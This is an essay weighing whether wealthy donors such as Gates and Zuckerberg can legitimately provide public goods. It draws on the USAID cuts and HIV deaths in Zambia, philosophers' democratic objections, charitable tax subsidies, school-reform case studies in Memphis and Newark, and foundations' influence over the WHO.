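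Karlan's team had the best evidence, though only for Zambia. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) explains the method. PEPFAR had divided the country between two American agencies, with USAID running clinics in the south and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the north. The freeze disrupted the CDC's clinics for a week or two and USAID's for months, so comparing the two areas separates the effect of the freeze from anything that hit the whole country. A year later, deaths among HIV patients in the USAID areas were 26% higher, an increase of 625 deaths.

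The Zambian figures make it very hard to believe Rubio's claim that nobody died because of the cuts. Karlan was USAID's chief economist until he resigned in February 2025, so he is not a neutral party, and the two areas may have differed in some way his team couldn't measure. But HIV testing dropped in the first three months after the freeze and deaths began to rise 10 to 15 months after it, which is the order we would expect if the freeze was the cause.

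According to *HIV and the Volatile New World Order*, the dismantling of foreign aid went ahead through the Department of Government Efficiency, a new cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk. In February 2025 he wrote on X, the social network he owns, that it had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". Musk had never stood for election, but he had spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the presidency, and he acted with the president's authority. Great wealth can therefore help one person to get a public good stopped, as well as to fund one without anybody's agreement.

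A tax-funded programme can depend on one person's decision almost as much as a gift does. The administration stopped aid spending that Congress had already approved and sought its agreement only afterwards, and patients found clinics shut. When Congress did vote, it cancelled billions of dollars of other aid but only $500 million of a $10 billion global health budget. A defender of elected government can fairly say that legislators were more reliable than the president.

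Foundations said at once that they could not fill the gap left by the US aid cuts, and the Gates Foundation said early in 2025 that no foundation or group of foundations could. Former USAID staff listed the most cost-effective cancelled projects for private donors and steered roughly $110 million to those projects, about 1.5% of the fall in the agency's spending. Other governments didn't help much either, since many were cutting aid in the same year. Nigeria approved an extra $200 million for health, while American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

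The Gates Foundation is the only private body that works on anything like the same scale. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would spend more than $200 billion by 2045, twice what it had given in its first 25 years, and then close. He is giving it 99% of his remaining fortune, which The Boston Globe's *Bill Gates pledges his remaining fortune to the Gates Foundation* put at about $107 billion. The planned spending averages about $10 billion a year, but the foundation was already planning to spend about $9 billion in 2026. Most of the new money will sustain the current pace for longer, so very little of it can replace American aid now. That aid was between $35.6 billion and $61.2 billion a year in the five years before the cuts, according to The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed*.

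Private giving is plainly too small to replace a government's, but private wealth is large enough. The $7.5 billion fall in USAID's spending was less than a tenth of one per cent of what American billionaires own, and even $61.2 billion a year would be well under one per cent. Any of the ten or so richest could have covered the fall alone for a year, but each could reasonably hope that another would, and few had ever given on that scale. Friedman's argument works only if the rich want the good enough to pay for it, and nearly all of them seem not to have wanted HIV treatment abroad that much.

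Private funding can also stop. The Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045, according to the foundation's *The road to 2045*, and Warren Buffett has said that his gifts to it will end when he dies. The foundation's recipients at least have twenty years' notice, but no law requires other donors to give any.

### What the comparisons leave out

People remember philanthropy's successes more than its failures. Rockefeller money paid for improved wheat and rice, but it also paid for campaigns to eradicate hookworm and yellow fever, and both failed. Yellow fever turned out to infect monkeys as well as people, so work in towns could not eradicate it. The yellow fever campaign did produce a best-shot success, the vaccine developed by the foundation's researcher Max Theiler, which doctors still use. Bill Gates's foundation also spent heavily on American school reforms that achieved little.

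Suppose a hundred billionaires each back a project with a 5% chance of working. About five will succeed, and people will write books about those five. Readers of the books would think that billionaires were unusually good at choosing projects. Governments have something like the opposite problem, because their successes can go unnoticed. Once a disease is gone, nobody has a reason to think about who got rid of it.

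Many cases also combine private and government money. In 2000 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Governments now provide most of Gavi's money, and it says it has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. The foundation deserves credit for much more than its own share if its pledge persuaded governments to pay, but less if they would have bought the vaccines anyway. The same question applies to the libraries Andrew Carnegie gave to towns a century earlier, on the condition that they pay the running costs out of taxes.

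It is usually unclear what would have happened without the private money, but economists have tried to estimate this for the Green Revolution. In 2003 Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin used a model of world food markets to estimate that yields in poor countries would have been 20% to 24% lower in 2000 if farmers there had received no new crop varieties after 1965. They also estimated that yields would have been only 8% or 9% lower if the international research centres had been missing but each country's own plant breeders had carried on. So more than half of the gain would probably have come without the centres that Rockefeller and Ford began, and governments had been paying most of those centres' costs since the 1970s.

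## Does private provision wrong citizens even when it works?

The Gates Foundation's vaccine against meningitis A worked as hoped, but no electorate had authorised the foundation to choose that disease. Several political philosophers think a donor can wrong people by deciding for them, even when the decision turns out well. Their concern is legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that shape other people's lives.

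In *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe distinguishes two reasons democracy might be valuable. It might tend to produce good decisions, or it might matter in itself that people decide together. Whether donors spend better than governments is a question about results. We can set it aside by imagining a donor who is always right about which projects will do the most good. Any objection that still applies to this donor doesn't depend on donors making mistakes.

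### Money buys a larger say

1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity to influence decisions about matters they share.
2. Some gifts settle such matters, such as how a town teaches its children.
3. How much a person can give depends on how rich they are.
4. So these gifts give richer citizens more influence over shared matters than they should have.

Most people who value democracy accept something like equal opportunity for influence, which Bernholz, Cordelli and Reich include in their definition of democracy in *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*. It is harder to show that gifts settle shared questions. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings defends that claim with the example of schools in a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022). When American states were applying for federal education grants, the Gates Foundation offered money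 to states that could show they shared its plans for reform. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools, but the foundation's preferences counted for more than other people's because it could pay. American law forbids officials to accept personal gifts, as Lemos and Charles point out in *Patriotic Philanthropy?*, yet it lets private donors pay the government itself to carry out a project they favour.

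Gifts can also shape public debate before anyone votes. Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (2022) notes that donations pay for the associations and advocacy groups in which citizens argue about policy. If the rich can give without limit, these groups will lean towards what the rich prefer.

This argument applies even to a wise donor. Her school reforms may be the best available, but she still has more say over them than the parents do.

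The best reply is that a city can refuse a billionaire's help. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, pledged $100 million for school reform in Newark, New Jersey. The writer Freddie deBoer called this a violation of the residents' right to control their own schools. Scott Alexander replied in *Highlights From The Comments On Billionaire Philanthropy*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. As he understood it, the plan came from Newark's elected mayor, Cory Booker, and Zuckerberg only helped to pay for it, with a gift worth about 4% of the school budget.

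Newark is a poor example, though. The state of New Jersey had run the city's schools since 1995, so residents had not elected Booker to run them. A city's power to refuse a gift protects the people affected only if they control the officials who decide.

O'Keefe replies more broadly that every purchase is an exercise of power, because the money could have gone elsewhere, and that liberal societies don't ask voters to approve someone's decision to buy a $10 book. He sees no reason to treat gifts with more suspicion than selfish spending of the same size. A reader of his post objected that gifts, unlike book purchases, can take over the role of government. O'Keefe answered that failing to help people affects them as much as helping them does. Many critics of philanthropy would reject that, but he has a point against anyone who criticises only gifts, since an employer who closes a town's only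 factory changes more lives there than most donors do.

Both O'Keefe and Alexander also say that democracy has already approved of philanthropy, since elected legislators wrote the laws that permit and encourage it. Lechterman raised the same difficulty in 2023, when he and Saunders-Hastings reviewed each other's books in an exchange titled *The Tyranny of Generosity*, which is also the title of his book. Saunders-Hastings replied that communities do complain about gifts to schools, hospitals and museums that affect them, and that a national election doesn't settle those complaints. She thinks the people affected have to work out for themselves which matters are public. The name on a gallery is usually a private matter, but it became a public one when the name was Sackler, the family whose company sold the opioid OxyContin.

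She is right that a vote for a tax law isn't a vote for each gift made under it. But O'Keefe asks those who think legislators were too flawed to write good laws on giving why the same legislators would spend the money better.

### Would a limit on wealth restore equality?

Ingrid Robeyns wants an upper limit on wealth partly for the sake of political equality. *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism* (Timmer, 2018) summarises her argument that nobody should have more political influence just because they are richer, but that excessive wealth gives the rich more influence. Limiting such wealth therefore promotes political equality, which is a reason for a limit, though other reasons might outweigh it.

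The philosophers Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Dumitru object that taxing all income above a line at 100% would discourage people from earning it. The state would collect less than it could at a lower rate, and the benevolent rich would have nothing left to give. They also doubt that a limit would equalize political influence. Suppose everybody in a country has €100,000. One person spends it on an expensive holiday, while another joins a group of activists who pool theirs to influence politics. The activists will have far more influence, although everybody started with the same wealth.

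Timmer replies that a 100% tax is only one way to limit wealth. He points to the Italian writer Eugenio Rignano, who wanted to tax older inheritances more heavily. A founder could leave $1 billion to her son at a low rate. When the son died, the state would heavily tax whatever he passed on from that $1 billion, but only lightly tax what he had added himself. People would keep a reason to work, and family fortunes would shrink over the generations. However, Gates, Bezos, Musk and Zuckerberg made their own fortunes, so this scheme would not reduce their influence while they lived.

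On the activists, Timmer concedes that a limit on wealth can't guarantee equality, but he thinks it would help alongside other measures, because people would have to spend more similar shares of their wealth to buy influence. This seems right, since two people with €100,000 who choose to spend it differently are much closer to political equals than a billionaire and a bus driver.

A limit on wealth would also remove the large fortunes that Friedman's argument relies on. If nobody could own more than $10 million, paying for a $10 billion project would take at least a thousand people giving everything they had, and each would be tempted to leave the giving to the others. Friedman values large fortunes because they make their owners independent. Robeyns, in her democratic argument, treats that independence as a threat, so the two would still disagree even if the owners were wiser.

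### Help without a say

The journalist Anand Giridharadas makes a different complaint in *Winners Take All* (2018). He argues that people who receive help through democratic institutions are also citizens who take part in choosing it, whereas private help, however efficient, divides people into givers and takers. His argument holds only if people should have a say in how others help them and private giving denies them one.

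Saunders-Hastings develops this into an account of paternalism, which she defines in her Examining Ethics interview as trying to influence, coerce or manipulate people for their own good, in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. She thinks a gift can be paternalistic even though it coerces nobody and only adds an option, because an unequal relationship can develop when recipients have to keep deferring to what a donor thinks is good for them. In her view, philosophers overlook this relationship because they often assume that paternalism requires coercion. Giving someone $10 worth of soap and toilet paper because they might waste $10 in cash is paternalistic, but sending vaccines to a country where people can't buy them may not be, since cash wouldn't get them the vaccine.

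Donors can answer this objection by changing how they give. O'Keefe cites GiveDirectly, a charity that sends poor households cash and runs local call centres where they can ask questions or complain. He also warns against always deferring to a recipient community, which may neglect some of its own members. For example, if village elders don't want a girl to go to school, a donor who respects their decision does little for her.

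This objection applies to the wise donor only if she overrides what recipients want. If she does, being right does not excuse her, because Saunders-Hastings objects to treating people's judgement as inferior even when it is inferior. But the objection matters much less for most public goods than for personal services. A scientist can read a published paper without deferring to whoever funded it, and a farmer who doesn't like a new rice variety can keep planting the old one.

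Giridharadas's contrast also works only within one country. The Zambian patients who got HIV treatment from PEPFAR could not vote for Congress, so the American government was a giver and they were takers, just as they would have been with a foundation. Saunders-Hastings suggests asking how foreign gifts change democracy in the receiving country. If a foreign government or private donor runs the clinics, people may stop holding their own government responsible for them.

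### Duties that citizens owe one another

In a 2016 essay, the political theorist Eric Beerbohm described what he called the free-provider problem. A free provider, the reverse of a free rider, pays for everything and leaves other people with nothing to contribute. Beerbohm thinks this is wrong when citizens owe the good to one another.

1. Citizens owe one another certain things as a matter of justice, such as a basic income or shelter.
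2. Each of them should do a fair share of providing these things, through institutions they run together.
3. A rich person who provides them alone prevents the others from doing their share.
4. So private provision leaves a duty unfulfilled, even if everybody gets what they are owed.

Suppose the river destroys a family's house, and the village owes them a new one. If the big landowner builds it, the family has a home, but the other households have done nothing for them. Duvoux (2018), in *Extraordinary Men*, reports Beerbohm's conclusion that a society can't delegate justice to a few of its members, even if they would deliver it more efficiently. The objection therefore applies fully to a donor who gives wisely.

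Lechterman agrees that something is wrong here but thinks Beerbohm has misidentified it. His lecture slides, *Is the Private Provision of Public Goods Illegitimate?*, describe an imaginary country where every citizen has paid a fair share of tax. A storm tears open the plane carrying the money, which lands on Zuckerberg's porch, and an obscure law lets him keep it. He spends all of it brilliantly on public needs. Everybody has contributed fairly, yet most people would still object. Lechterman concludes that the main problem is that nobody elected Zuckerberg to administer justice. He says that citizens without some control over whoever makes the decisions are like hotel guests instead of homeowners.

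The story is less decisive than it looks, because readers may be reacting to Zuckerberg keeping money that other people paid for another purpose, rather than to his making the decisions. If the citizens had agreed to give him the money, most of the discomfort might disappear, though Lechterman could reply that this is because they would then have authorised him.

In *The Tyranny of Generosity*, Lechterman limits the objection to matters of basic justice. He argues in the chapter *Of Sovereignty and Saints* that citizens should keep public control over goods closely tied to fundamental rights, duties and opportunities, such as police, defence and a decent minimum income. He thinks private giving is a good way to supply the many other public goods. The objection probably wouldn't apply to ageing research or rockets. It may apply to access to a vaccine against a deadly disease but not to its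 invention, since a particular society plausibly doesn't have to invent one but does have to make sure its own citizens can get it.

That boundary is hard to draw. In her review of Lechterman's book, Saunders-Hastings asks whether donors may buy a school's newest textbooks but not pay for its buses or train its teachers. Answering would require citizens to agree on what justice demands, and they don't. Lechterman accepts that someone would have to judge services case by case. Saunders-Hastings also wonders how much control citizens lose when their government ignores them anyway.

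The strongest reply is that people may die while they wait for their fellow citizens to do their duty. Lechterman grants this and wouldn't ban private giving for poverty or illness, because a ban could do more harm than the giving. But he wants such help to be temporary and to build up a government's ability to take over. So even if Beerbohm and Lechterman are right, a donor facing a neglected disease should usually still give, and the citizens and officials who left the job to her are mainly responsible for the wrong.

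### Taxpayers pay part of the bill

Tax breaks cover part of the cost of American donors' gifts. Since January 2026, people in the top income-tax bracket have saved up to 35 cents of income tax for each dollar they give, down from 37 cents. Those who give away shares that have risen in value also avoid the capital gains tax of up to 23.8% that they would owe on the gain if they sold them. Gifts are also exempt from the estate tax, which takes 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million.

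How much the government loses depends on what the donor would otherwise have done. Suppose a founder gives away $100 of shares that originally cost her almost nothing, and leaves the resulting income-tax saving to her heirs.

| What she would otherwise have done with the shares | Tax lost on a $100 gift |
|---|---|
| Sold them and left the money to her heirs | $75 |
| Kept them until death and left them to her heirs | $61 |
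| Kept them until death and found a way round the estate tax | $35 |

In the top row, selling would have brought in $23.80 in capital gains tax, and the estate tax would have taken 40% of the remaining $76.20, or $30.48. The gift also saves her $35 in income tax, but the estate tax later takes back $14 of that. The total tax loss is a little over $75, close to the Institute for Policy Studies' maximum of 74 cents per dollar.

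Many billionaires get less than this, because they report little income compared with their wealth. A founder can deduct shares given to her own foundation only up to 20% of her income each year, but she can carry the rest forward for five years. Most taxpayers got no deduction until 2026, when the law began to let them deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple. Someone in the 12% bracket saves $12 on a $100 gift. In recent years, the government has estimated that the income-tax deduction costs very roughly $60 billion a year.

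Critics argue that everyone who helps pay for something should have an equal say in it. The charitable tax deduction makes all taxpayers help pay for causes that individual donors choose, and it gives the most help to the richest donors. Reich (2018), in *Rob Reich Responds*, calls it "indefensible" from the standpoint of equality.

Some donors deny that the deduction is a subsidy. *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* (2019), a review of Reich's book published by the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, also describes it as a guardrail between the state and independent charities. A common defence of the deduction, that people shouldn't pay income tax on money they have given away, is reasonable for a salary but not for the founder's shares. She never paid income tax on their growth, yet she can deduct their full market value from her other income.

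Alexander worries about what charities would lose without the tax break. If it provides 37% of the money available to a charity that saves ten million lives, he calculates, removing it would mean 3.7 million fewer lives saved. The calculation assumes donors wouldn't give more to make up the difference, and it leaves out what the government would do with the extra revenue.

This objection is much weaker against the wise donor. If her $100 gift costs the Treasury $61 and does more good than $61 of public spending, taxpayers come out ahead and can complain only that she made the choice. If the gift went to a polo club, they could also complain about the waste. This objection is also the easiest to remove, because Congress could end the tax break without stopping anyone from giving.

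Reich also mentions an objection to how the donor got her fortune. Someone who steals a wallet and donates the contents is still a thief, and Immanuel Kant doubted that rich people deserve credit for helping the poor if unjust governments made them rich. On this view the donor is repaying a debt, so she has no special right to choose who gets the money, even if she would choose wisely. But the argument applies only to unjust fortunes, and defenders of large fortunes usually think that most are earned fairly.

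### What if the voters are wrong?

In his original Slate Star Codex post, Alexander answers the democratic objections with polls on whom the public trusts. In 2019, when he wrote it, 19% of Americans approved of Congress and 76% approved of Bill Gates. Another survey found that the public had more confidence in philanthropy than in Congress, the courts or state governments. He thinks it is strange to describe moving money from people the public likes to an institution it loathes as democratic.

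But people can like someone without authorising them to decide. Voters can dislike Congress because their opponents also have a say in it, and still prefer it to rule by somebody popular. Zuckerberg got only 24% in the same polls, so the public's trust in one donor does not extend to donors in general.

Alexander warns that criticism pushes the rich to buy yachts instead of giving, partly because he had heard constant criticism of Zuckerberg's gift to Newark but nothing about his $59 million mansion at Lake Tahoe. Of 25 popular tweets he looked at about the Newark gift, 19 were negative, but of 25 about Gates and malaria, only six were negative and 15 were positive. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people object to particular gifts more than to giving, so a billionaire who wants praise has a reason to give well. Even if criticism did reduce giving, critics would have a reason to be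 careful, but they could still be right.

Alexander's argument from pluralism is stronger. Katharine McCormick, an heiress, paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill, which politicians were reluctant to fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supported bail for people who were in jail because they could not afford it. Alexander thinks the government would have spent the couple's money on more prosecutors and prison guards.

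The bail example also raises a point most democratic theorists accept, that majorities may not do whatever they like. This is why many countries let unelected judges strike down laws that violate basic rights. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, for example, thinks political equality normally outweighs other considerations, but not the most fundamental requirements of justice. If he is right, a donor may be justified in preventing deaths that voters would have allowed, even though she acts undemocratically.

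This argument applies to malaria nets but not concert halls, and only when no more democratic method would prevent the same harm. It may also justify more than the donor wants. If preventing deaths justifies ignoring the voters, it might also justify a ruler seizing her fortune and spending all of it on malaria.

O'Keefe also questions whether a national vote is very democratic when the people affected live elsewhere. He argues that letting Bezos, Gates and Buffett vote on where his donations go wouldn't be democratic, because they are few and unusually rich. American voters are far more numerous, but they too are rich by world standards, and when he was writing they gave about 1.2% of federal spending to foreign aid. He thinks a donor who gives everyone's interests equal weight may be closer to the spirit of democracy than a government that answers only to its own citizens. Such a donor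 may well be fairer to foreigners, but they can't vote her out either. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt the government's authority over foreigners' lives, but not a reason to accept the donor's.

### Reich's case for foundations

In *Just Giving*, Reich (2018) takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He once thought that charity had to help the poor to be justified. He now applies equality mainly to how much influence each citizen has over what charity supports. He regards big philanthropy as an unaccountable form of power, but he still thinks a democracy has reasons to allow foundations.

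Pluralism is one argument for foundations, since they can support ideas of the public good that the majority doesn't share. Reich himself thinks this argument is limited, because small donations from ordinary people can also provide variety, and foundations add mainly the tastes of the wealthy.

He relies more on what he calls discovery. Companies need customers and politicians need votes, so both avoid projects that may take decades or fail. A foundation needs neither, and this lack of accountability lets it test a risky policy over a long period. If the policy works, voters can adopt it, and if it doesn't, the public has learned something at little expense.

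Crowds can pay for experiments too. Small donations to the March of Dimes helped pay for the polio vaccine, and thousands of people could fund a trial of a new green technology the same way, without giving any one of them great power. But a crowd has to overcome free riding each time, and it may find it hard to keep giving for 20 years to something with no results to report. Crowdfunding is a good reason not to leave discovery entirely to the rich, but it probably can't replace them.

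Duvoux suggests that governments may think short-term partly because politicians have cut taxes and handed government responsibilities to private bodies, and that the growth of philanthropy is part of the same change. If so, foundations are taking credit for solving a problem that their donors' politics helped to create. This is plausible for the United States, but even in a country with high taxes, regular elections would still give politicians a reason to think short-term.

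The Philanthropy Roundtable review accuses Reich of inconsistency. He approvingly quotes a description of Gates as the nation's unelected school superintendent, yet the Gates Foundation's work on schools looks like the sort of experiment he defends. Reich could answer with the example of Andrew Carnegie's libraries, which he thinks were democratic in spirit. A town could turn down Carnegie's offer if it didn't want to pay a library's running costs. By that standard, a foundation may try out a school reform, but it shouldn't use grants to get the reform adopted before voters have seen the results.

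The discovery argument for private giving, unlike the objections from equality and shared duty, depends heavily on how well donors choose. If donors rarely try experiments, the prospect of experiments is a weak reason to accept their unaccountable power. Most of the biggest American donors stick to organisations they already know, so the argument is a stronger defence of what foundations could do than of what most of them do now.

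## Who can correct a wealthy funder who is mistaken?

Rob Reich values foundations' freedom from voters and customers, but that freedom also protects projects that will never work. Someone then has to find out that a project is failing, judge whether it should continue, and have some way to make the funder listen.

Accountability, in a well-known 2007 account by the political scientist Mark Bovens, requires people to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and make them face consequences. Suppose the village council builds a river bank badly and it leaks. Residents can read the surveyor's report, question the councillors at a public meeting and vote them out. If a big landowner had built the same bank, residents would see the same leak and could complain just as much, but the landowner wouldn't have to come to a meeting and residents couldn't vote them out.

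The British politician Tony Benn had five questions for powerful people, which *Public Actors Without Public Values* adapts for technology firms. The last was "how can we get rid of you?" Nobody can get rid of most rich donors, although people can sometimes refuse their money.

| | What people can learn | Who can judge | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected official | Public budgets, audits, press reports | Voters, legislators, courts | Loss of office; a court can overturn the decision |
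| Head of a listed company | Audited accounts, sales, press reports | Board, shareholders, customers, regulators, courts | Lost sales, dismissal, fines |
| American foundation | A yearly tax return that lists its grants, any evaluations it publishes, press reports | Trustees, whom the donor usually picks; tax officials and courts, if somebody misuses the money | Fines or closure for misuse; bad publicity for an honest mistake |
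| Donor who spends directly | Whatever the donor discloses, press reports | The donor and the press | Bad publicity |

The table makes elected officials look slightly easier to correct than they are. Most voters never look at an audit, and more than 90% of House of Representatives members who seek reelection usually win. The people a decision harms may also have no vote, like the HIV patients in Zambia. But a court or an auditor can act even when voters aren't paying attention.

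Regulators catch foundations that misuse money. New York's attorney general sued Donald Trump's foundation in 2018. The foundation agreed to close, and a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million. But nobody could have sued it for honestly funding a bad project. There is good reason for this limit, because a regulator with the power to punish unwise grants could also use it against unpopular ones.

### Do company heads answer to the public more than officials do?

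Flanigan and Freiman think corporate leaders tend to be more accountable to their fellow citizens than public officials are. Part of their reasoning, given in an interview with Mohamed (*Don't hate billionaires like Jeff Bezos*), is that people get rich in a market by selling things customers choose to buy, whereas officials can get most people to pay only by threatening them. AIER, a free-market research institute, makes the related point that customers can leave without justifying themselves to anyone.

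Customers do have more reason to pay attention than voters. If I dislike my phone, I can replace it with one I choose, whatever everybody else does, but my vote has perhaps one chance in five million of changing who becomes president. A company that sells bad phones also finds out within months.

Only customers can correct a company by leaving, and this works best for complaints about the product. A family living beside a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it. Customers with more money also have more influence. Shareholders can't remove some founders either. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook, so the other shareholders couldn't dismiss him even if they all wanted to.

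The claim that customers can correct a wealthy donor by taking their business elsewhere is weakest for a donor who has moved their money out of the company that earned it. Bill Gates made his fortune at Microsoft but now keeps most of it in other investments, so a parent in Memphis who disliked his ideas about teachers could hardly change them by switching software.

*Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* discusses a related argument by the economist Milton Friedman, David Friedman's father. He said that a manager who sincerely pursues social aims becomes "in effect a public employee, a civil servant", and that people should elect their civil servants. He thought this result absurd and concluded that managers should stick to business. He was writing about managers who spend their shareholders' money, and he had no objection to owners giving away their own. But a donor who takes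 on part of a school board's work is in a similar position, because the donor's success with customers gives parents no say over what happens in the classroom. Flanigan and Freiman's argument may well hold for people as buyers, but it fails for most people who receive a gift.

### Two attempts to fix schools

In 2009 the Gates Foundation began paying three American school districts, in Memphis, Pittsburgh and the Tampa area, and four organisations that run charter schools (publicly funded but independently managed) to measure how good each teacher was. They were to use the scores in hiring, training, pay and dismissal, so that poor and minority pupils in particular would get better teachers.

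RAND and the American Institutes for Research followed the Gates programme for six years. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) reported in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* that it had missed its goals for achievement and graduation. Most sites rated only 1% or 2% of their teachers ineffective, which left them little to act on. Weak teachers became more likely to leave, but good ones were no more likely to stay. Pupils did about as well as pupils in similar schools elsewhere, apart from gains in high-school English in some places and a loss in younger children's maths at the charter schools. Three of the four states brought in their own teacher-evaluation rules during the same years, so the comparison schools were trying some of the same ideas and the evaluation could measure only what the Gates programme added.

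The sites spent $597 million on the reforms, according to a later summary, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). The foundation gave $237 million of it. Most of the remaining $360 million came from the sites' own budgets and federal grants, so others, mainly taxpayers, spent about $1.50 for every dollar the foundation gave. The foundation had required each site to find matching funds, according to an earlier report on the programme, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (American Institutes for Research, 2016).

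The true cost was probably higher. In Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, education researcher Jay Greene pointed out that staff time spent on the evaluations cost about $73 million in one year. If every year was similar, the initiative's total cost was more than $1 billion, and the foundation paid about a fifth of it.

The foundation deserves credit for the excellent information about the programme. It paid for the evaluation, as Education Week (2018) reported, and the evaluators published hundreds of pages of unfavourable findings. The sanctions were much weaker, because voters could punish a school board that had accepted the money but had no power over the foundation that designed the programme.

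The $100 million that Zuckerberg pledged to Newark's schools in 2010 was almost the opposite case, in which the public was poorly informed but reacted strongly. According to Teachers College's *What Did Mark Zuckerberg Learn in Newark?*, residents heard about the gift on Oprah Winfrey's television show, along with the rest of the country. Cami Anderson, the state-appointed superintendent, presented her plan to close neighbourhood schools at an invitation-only reception. The journalist Dale Russakoff, whose reporting Longreads (2014) excerpts, found consultants earning $1,000 a day. "Everybody's getting paid, but Raheem still can't read," said Vivian Cox Fraser, who ran the local Urban League.

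Newark's voters didn't control the schools, but they could choose a mayor. In 2014 they elected Ras Baraka, a school principal who had sharply criticised Anderson. A new superintendent replaced Anderson in 2015, and in 2017 the state agreed to hand the schools back to the city.

By then the results had begun to improve. *School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues, 2017) compared pupils' yearly progress with that of similar children elsewhere in New Jersey. Progress fell at first, but by the fifth year it was significantly better than before the reforms in English and about the same in maths. Moves to better schools accounted for 62% of the English gain. The share of younger pupils in charter schools rose from 14% to 32%, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *CEPR Releases First Findings on Newark School Reforms* (2017). In a later study summarised by Giving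 Compass, children assigned to most of the city's charter schools improved more than they would have in district schools.

How much credit the reforms deserve is uncertain. The state changed its tests just as the scores rose, and Zuckerberg's own philanthropic organisation paid for the 2017 study, according to Chalkbeat's *The $100 million question* (2017). The National Education Policy Center argued that several nearby districts with similar pupils made similar gains in English without Newark's reforms. The early decline also hurt pupils who started sixth grade in 2011, who went through all three bad years and left for high school before the recovery.

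Newark also shows that the public can judge too early. Voters chose Baraka when test results were at their worst, though many also objected to school closures and to how little anyone had consulted them. Newark Public Schools now reports substantial gains since local control returned, though the district, like a foundation, is not neutral about its own record.

### When the experts need the funder's money

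Specialists are often the only people who can tell a donor that an idea is bad, and in global health many of them depend on the donor's grants. In February 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization. Kochi complained that leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" because the Gates Foundation funded so many of them, and that independent reviewers were getting harder to find. He thought the evidence was too weak for a policy the foundation favoured, giving infants doses of a malaria drug during routine vaccination visits. The WHO recommended the policy two years later, so he may have been wrong about the drug, but he could still have been right that reviewers who rely on a funder's money are poorly placed to oppose the funder.

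Reubi (2018), in *Epidemiological accountability*, reports complaints that scientists censor themselves for fear of losing grants. But he argues that foundations have also introduced their own form of accountability, which combines auditing methods with the health statistics of epidemiologists. He studied an anti-smoking campaign in developing countries, to which Michael Bloomberg gave nearly $1 billion and the Gates Foundation $125 million. Grantees wrote monthly and quarterly reports, and the people handing out the grants phoned them up to twice a week. This checking probably reduces waste, but it doesn't make the foundations answer to the grantees.

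Member countries vote on the WHO's budget, but the Gates Foundation does not. Its influence comes mostly from earmarking, which means giving money for a purpose the donor chooses. The foundation gave the WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, and more than half went to vaccine projects and polio, according to BMJ Group. The researchers who found this had no complaint about cases where other donors pay for what the foundation leaves out. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* quotes them as saying that when nobody does, the result is a "pocket of poverty" in the WHO's budget. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, said in 2014 that her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests", according to Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020).

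The foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023. Its share has probably risen since the United States completed its withdrawal in January 2026 (KFF, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, 2026). The United States had been providing roughly 15% of the revenue. If nobody replaces that money and the foundation gives as much as before, its share would rise from 9.5% to about 11%, or from the 12% that Gigafact gives for 2020 to about 14%. The WHO's accounts for 2026 and 2027 will show the actual figure.

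Governments could reduce this influence by giving more money without conditions. Membership dues, which donors can't earmark, made up only 16% of the WHO's budget in 2020–21, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Members have agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31, and the WHO (2025) announced a 20% increase. But the WHO also cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, a reduction close to the $1.28 billion that the United States gave in 2022–23, as Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US* noted. China now pays the most in dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary gifts remained low in 2025.

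Rich countries can come to depend on foundations too. For *Private capital in a public field* (2026), Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint interviewed 11 people who work on global health in Germany, from government, universities, campaign groups, companies and foundations. They credited foundations with keeping German politicians interested in global health and bringing together people who otherwise wouldn't talk. Many also thought the Gates Foundation had narrowed the debate to diseases and technical fixes with measurable results, at the expense of issues like health systems and poverty.

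One government interviewee described a "circular industry". The Gates Foundation pays into the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Global Fund pays campaign groups, which then lobby governments for more money. Another interviewee, from the private sector, said that a manager who has to choose between speaking up and keeping 20 colleagues in work will take the money and "swallow critique".

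Eleven interviews can show how such pressure works but not how common it is, and the study did not check people's impressions against budgets. The refusals may be as informative as the interviews. Gerdkamp and colleagues approached 18 people in government and foundations, and only four took part. Several who declined feared that others would recognise their views or that taking part would harm their careers.

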